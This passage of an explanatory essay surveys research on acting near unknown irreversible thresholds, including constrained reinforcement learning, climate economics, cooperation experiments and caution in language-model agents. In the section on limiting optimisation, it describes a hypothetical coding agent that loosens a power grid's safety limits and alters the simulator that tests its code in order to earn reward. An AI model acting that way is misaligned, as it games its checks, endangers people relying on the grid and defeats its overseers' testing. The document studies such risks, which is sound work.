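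The number of states is finite and the agent learns about each one separately, so neighbouring states can have very different costs. The regret bound grows as the safe policy's slack, the gap between its cost and the limit, shrinks. If the limit is 10, replacing a safe policy that has a cost of 8 with one that has a cost of 9 halves the slack and doubles the main term of the bound. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) proves for a related problem that regret must depend on the slack if total violations grow more slowly than the square root of the running time.

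These guarantees are poorly suited to irreparable harm because they limit only the *expected* cost. Suppose a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01. A policy with a 1% chance of catastrophe in every episode then counts as having no violations, however many episodes it runs for. The agent also learns about costs by incurring them, and is reset after each episode. If a hidden threshold makes one state fatal, the agent may have to visit that state to discover this.

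### A finite list of possible worlds

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies settings where mistakes can be irreversible. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how an advisor behaves, one of which is true. The advisor never takes an action that ruins long-term prospects, and always has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent acts alone only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list, and otherwise lets the advisor act. The agent removes a hypothesis once its probability falls below a set level.

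If a threshold could be at any of 1,000 positions, there are 1,000 hypotheses, and the risk can jump from 0 to 1 at each position. But the bound on regret grows with the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5 and shrinks only with the fourth root of the planning horizon, which is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Ten times as many hypotheses require a horizon about a million times as long for the same bound.

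The list of hypotheses can quickly become unmanageable, since twenty thresholds with ten possible positions each give 10^20 combinations. If the true combination is missing from the list, the guarantee does not apply. The agent may also discard the true hypothesis after a run of misleading evidence, but the bound accounts for that.

### Limiting how hard an agent optimises

A designer can also limit the agent's ability to find extreme plans. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that runs a power grid's software and earns reward for preventing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a very capable agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It also alters the simulator that tests its code. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to do either.

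Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The basic theorem assumes the opposite of smoothness. It treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about a similar one. They also give a version in which the agent can generalise within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the problem remains.

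Their remedy keeps the agent close to a harmless baseline, such as a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world. The agent's chance of choosing a plan is the baseline's chance multiplied by exp(λ × the plan's score), rescaled so that the chances add to 1. The number λ measures how hard the agent optimises. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no plan can become more than exp(λ) times as likely as under the baseline. The chance of catastrophe therefore can't rise by more than that factor, however sharply risk jumps from one plan to the next. The table applies this bound to a baseline with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

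| λ | Largest possible increase | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 148 times | 0.015% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 2.2% |
| 14 | 1.2 million times | no useful limit |

Marklund and colleagues also prove that for some λ and some scoring rule, the agent does better than the baseline, even if the rule contains very little information about the designers' wishes, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The proof does not identify which λ to use, and too high a value may lead to catastrophe. The calculation in the table also requires knowing that the baseline's risk is tiny, which is hard to establish if the baseline might be close to a hidden threshold. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an agent's capabilities also limits the good it can do.

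### Stepping towards an unknown threshold

People often have to decide how far to go without knowing where the limit is. Suppose the operators of a power grid are handing control to AI agents, and the grid will suffer permanent damage if the agents' share of control passes some threshold. At first, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The operators have reached 0.5 without harm, so the threshold must be between 0.5 and 1. Going to 0.6 covers a fifth of that range, so it carries a 20% risk.

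Ten steps of 0.01 carry the same total risk as a single step of 0.1. The first has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold and the tenth about 2.4%, because the remaining range gets shorter. The chance of completing all ten without crossing it is 80%. Taking smaller steps doesn't reduce the risk if the operators learn only that they haven't crossed the threshold yet.

Small steps do help if a warning arrives in time. Suppose a reliable warning appears within 0.02 of the threshold, and none has appeared at 0.5. Steps of 0.01 are then safe, because the warning always comes before the crossing, while a leap to 0.6 carries a risk of about 17%. If the warning exists for only half of the possible thresholds, small steps to 0.6 carry a risk of about 10%. Small steps also help if people can undo a slight overshoot but not a large one.

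The 20% depends on the initial belief about the threshold. For a quantity without a natural maximum, such as the number of agents in use, someone might instead consider each tenfold range equally likely to contain the threshold. Then, if the threshold is between 0.01 and 100, going from 0.5 to 0.6 has only a 3.4% chance of crossing it. Neither belief is obviously more reasonable for a kind of harm that has never happened.

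Even when operators agree on where the threshold is likely to be, the best place to stop depends on how far they have already gone. Suppose the benefit is proportional to the share the agents control, crossing the threshold destroys all of it, and the threshold is again equally likely at first to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Operators who have safely reached 0.3 and aim for a share y avoid crossing the threshold with probability (1 − y)/0.7. The average benefit is y × (1 − y)/0.7, which is highest at y = 0.5, so they should stop there. Operators who have already reached 0.7 should stay there, because going further is too risky and retreating would give up benefits without making them safer.

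Tsur and Zemel found a similar pattern for water supplies in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management* (1995). Pumping can ruin an aquifer once the water falls below an unknown level. They derived an interval of water levels, rather than a single ideal one, at which the best policy is to keep the level where it is.

### When the harm comes late

If damage appears as soon as the tipping point is crossed, as assumed so far, reaching 0.5 without harm shows that 0.5 is safe. It is much weaker evidence if the damage takes time to appear. Suppose the operators jumped straight from 0 to 0.5, and that after a crossing, the damage has a 10% chance of appearing each year.

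| Years without damage | Chance that the threshold lies behind them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 47% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 11% |
| 30 | 4% |

In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) analyse this kind of problem in a general model meant to cover climate change and pandemics. They use people's initial beliefs and the history of levels to calculate the chance that a catastrophe is already under way, which they call the "legacy of the past". Two groups at the same level can therefore need different policies if one reached it last year and the other 20 years ago.

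They find that people may stop experimenting and later resume. This can happen when there is a delay between triggering a catastrophe and seeing it, because each year without a catastrophe is evidence that past experiments did not trigger one. Without a delay, a planner who stops experimenting learns nothing more and so has no reason to resume. An earlier version, *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes* (2019), found that the best policy can combine rapid experiments with periods of waiting.

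A delay can also make the next step look less risky. One year after the jump to 0.5, going on to 0.6 adds about 10.5 percentage points to the chance of ruin, compared with 20 if 0.5 were known to be safe. The increase is smaller because the jump to 0.5 may already have triggered ruin that has not yet happened. A planner who weighs only the added risk could therefore be more willing to go on to 0.6 after a reckless jump to 0.5.

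If a harm from an AI model takes years to appear, developers will have released many more models before anyone knows whether the first one crossed a threshold.

### What unknown thresholds do to climate policy

Economists have quantified such decisions for the climate. In *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), a policymaker sets a carbon tax without knowing where a tipping point lies and learns more about its location from the climate's response in each period. The possibility of tipping lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. A 2012 working paper, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, found that this possibility raises the optimal near-term carbon tax by up to 45%.

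That working paper also considers a policymaker who dislikes not knowing the probabilities. In theory, this aversion could strengthen or weaken the response to tipping points, because it affects how the policymaker weighs both the chance of tipping and the world afterward, but in the simulations it raised the tax. *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) adds three tipping points that change one another's probability, so a planner must account for the risk that crossing one sets off the next.

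These models recommend slowing down and stopping sooner, but not stopping at once. In them, tipping changes how the climate behaves, and the policymaker can still respond afterwards. Their figures therefore should not be applied to a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to respond.

### Groups that face an uncertain threshold

A single planner bears all the harm from crossing a threshold. But when a group decides, uncertainty about the threshold can remove each member's reason to help avoid crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with groups of ten people in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Each player could contribute to a common fund, and everyone lost money if the total fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was 150, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely.

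Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss, but groups that did not know it almost always failed to do so. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

A simplified calculation shows why knowing the threshold matters. Suppose a contribution costs a player 1 euro and failure costs each player 15 euros. If the threshold is known and the group is one contribution short, making the missing contribution saves the player 15 euros. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 contributions, one more contribution lowers the chance of failure by one percentage point. That is worth only 0.15 euros to the player who pays for it, but 1.50 euros to the ten players together.

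With these numbers, contributing becomes worthwhile for an individual once the range is narrower than 15. In a second set of experiments, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found a similar dividing line in behaviour. Groups often avoided the threshold when the range was narrow but nearly always crossed it when the range was wider. Better science might therefore do little to increase cooperation until it locates a threshold quite precisely.

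Competing AI developers are in a similar position if they share an unknown threshold. Each gains from its own progress but bears only part of the added risk. The experiments involved students and small sums, however, and governments can impose penalties that the players could not.

### The cost of standing still

Strict caution gives up benefits, and it can also be dangerous. Suppose that staying at 0.5 leaves people exposed to a 1% chance each year of some other disaster, and that moving to 0.6 would remove this danger but carry a one-off risk of 20%. After about 22 years, the cumulative risk of staying at 0.5 also reaches 20%.

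The usual reply is that people can use the time to learn. If a five-year study could show whether the threshold lies below 0.6, waiting for it would carry a risk of about 5%. There is a four in five chance that people could then move safely. Otherwise they would stay at 0.5 and keep facing the yearly 1% risk. The total risk over 22 years is about 8%, much less than 20%. But this works only if a study can find the threshold without crossing it. Without such a study, waiting only delays the gamble, and people face the yearly 1% risk in the meantime.

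Caution can also leave helpfulness almost unchanged. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an experiment in which 12 language models each attempted 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers. Telling the models to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered the average helpfulness score by 0.03, both on scales from 0 to 3. Telling them only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut acknowledges that a general reminder to be safe might have worked as well.

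Quitting does little harm when somebody else can finish the task later, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may kill the patient. Plaut accepts that some risks are necessary and argues that an AI system should leave those decisions to a supervisor. That helps if the supervisor knows more than the system, but a supervisor who also doesn't know where the threshold lies faces the same 20% risk.
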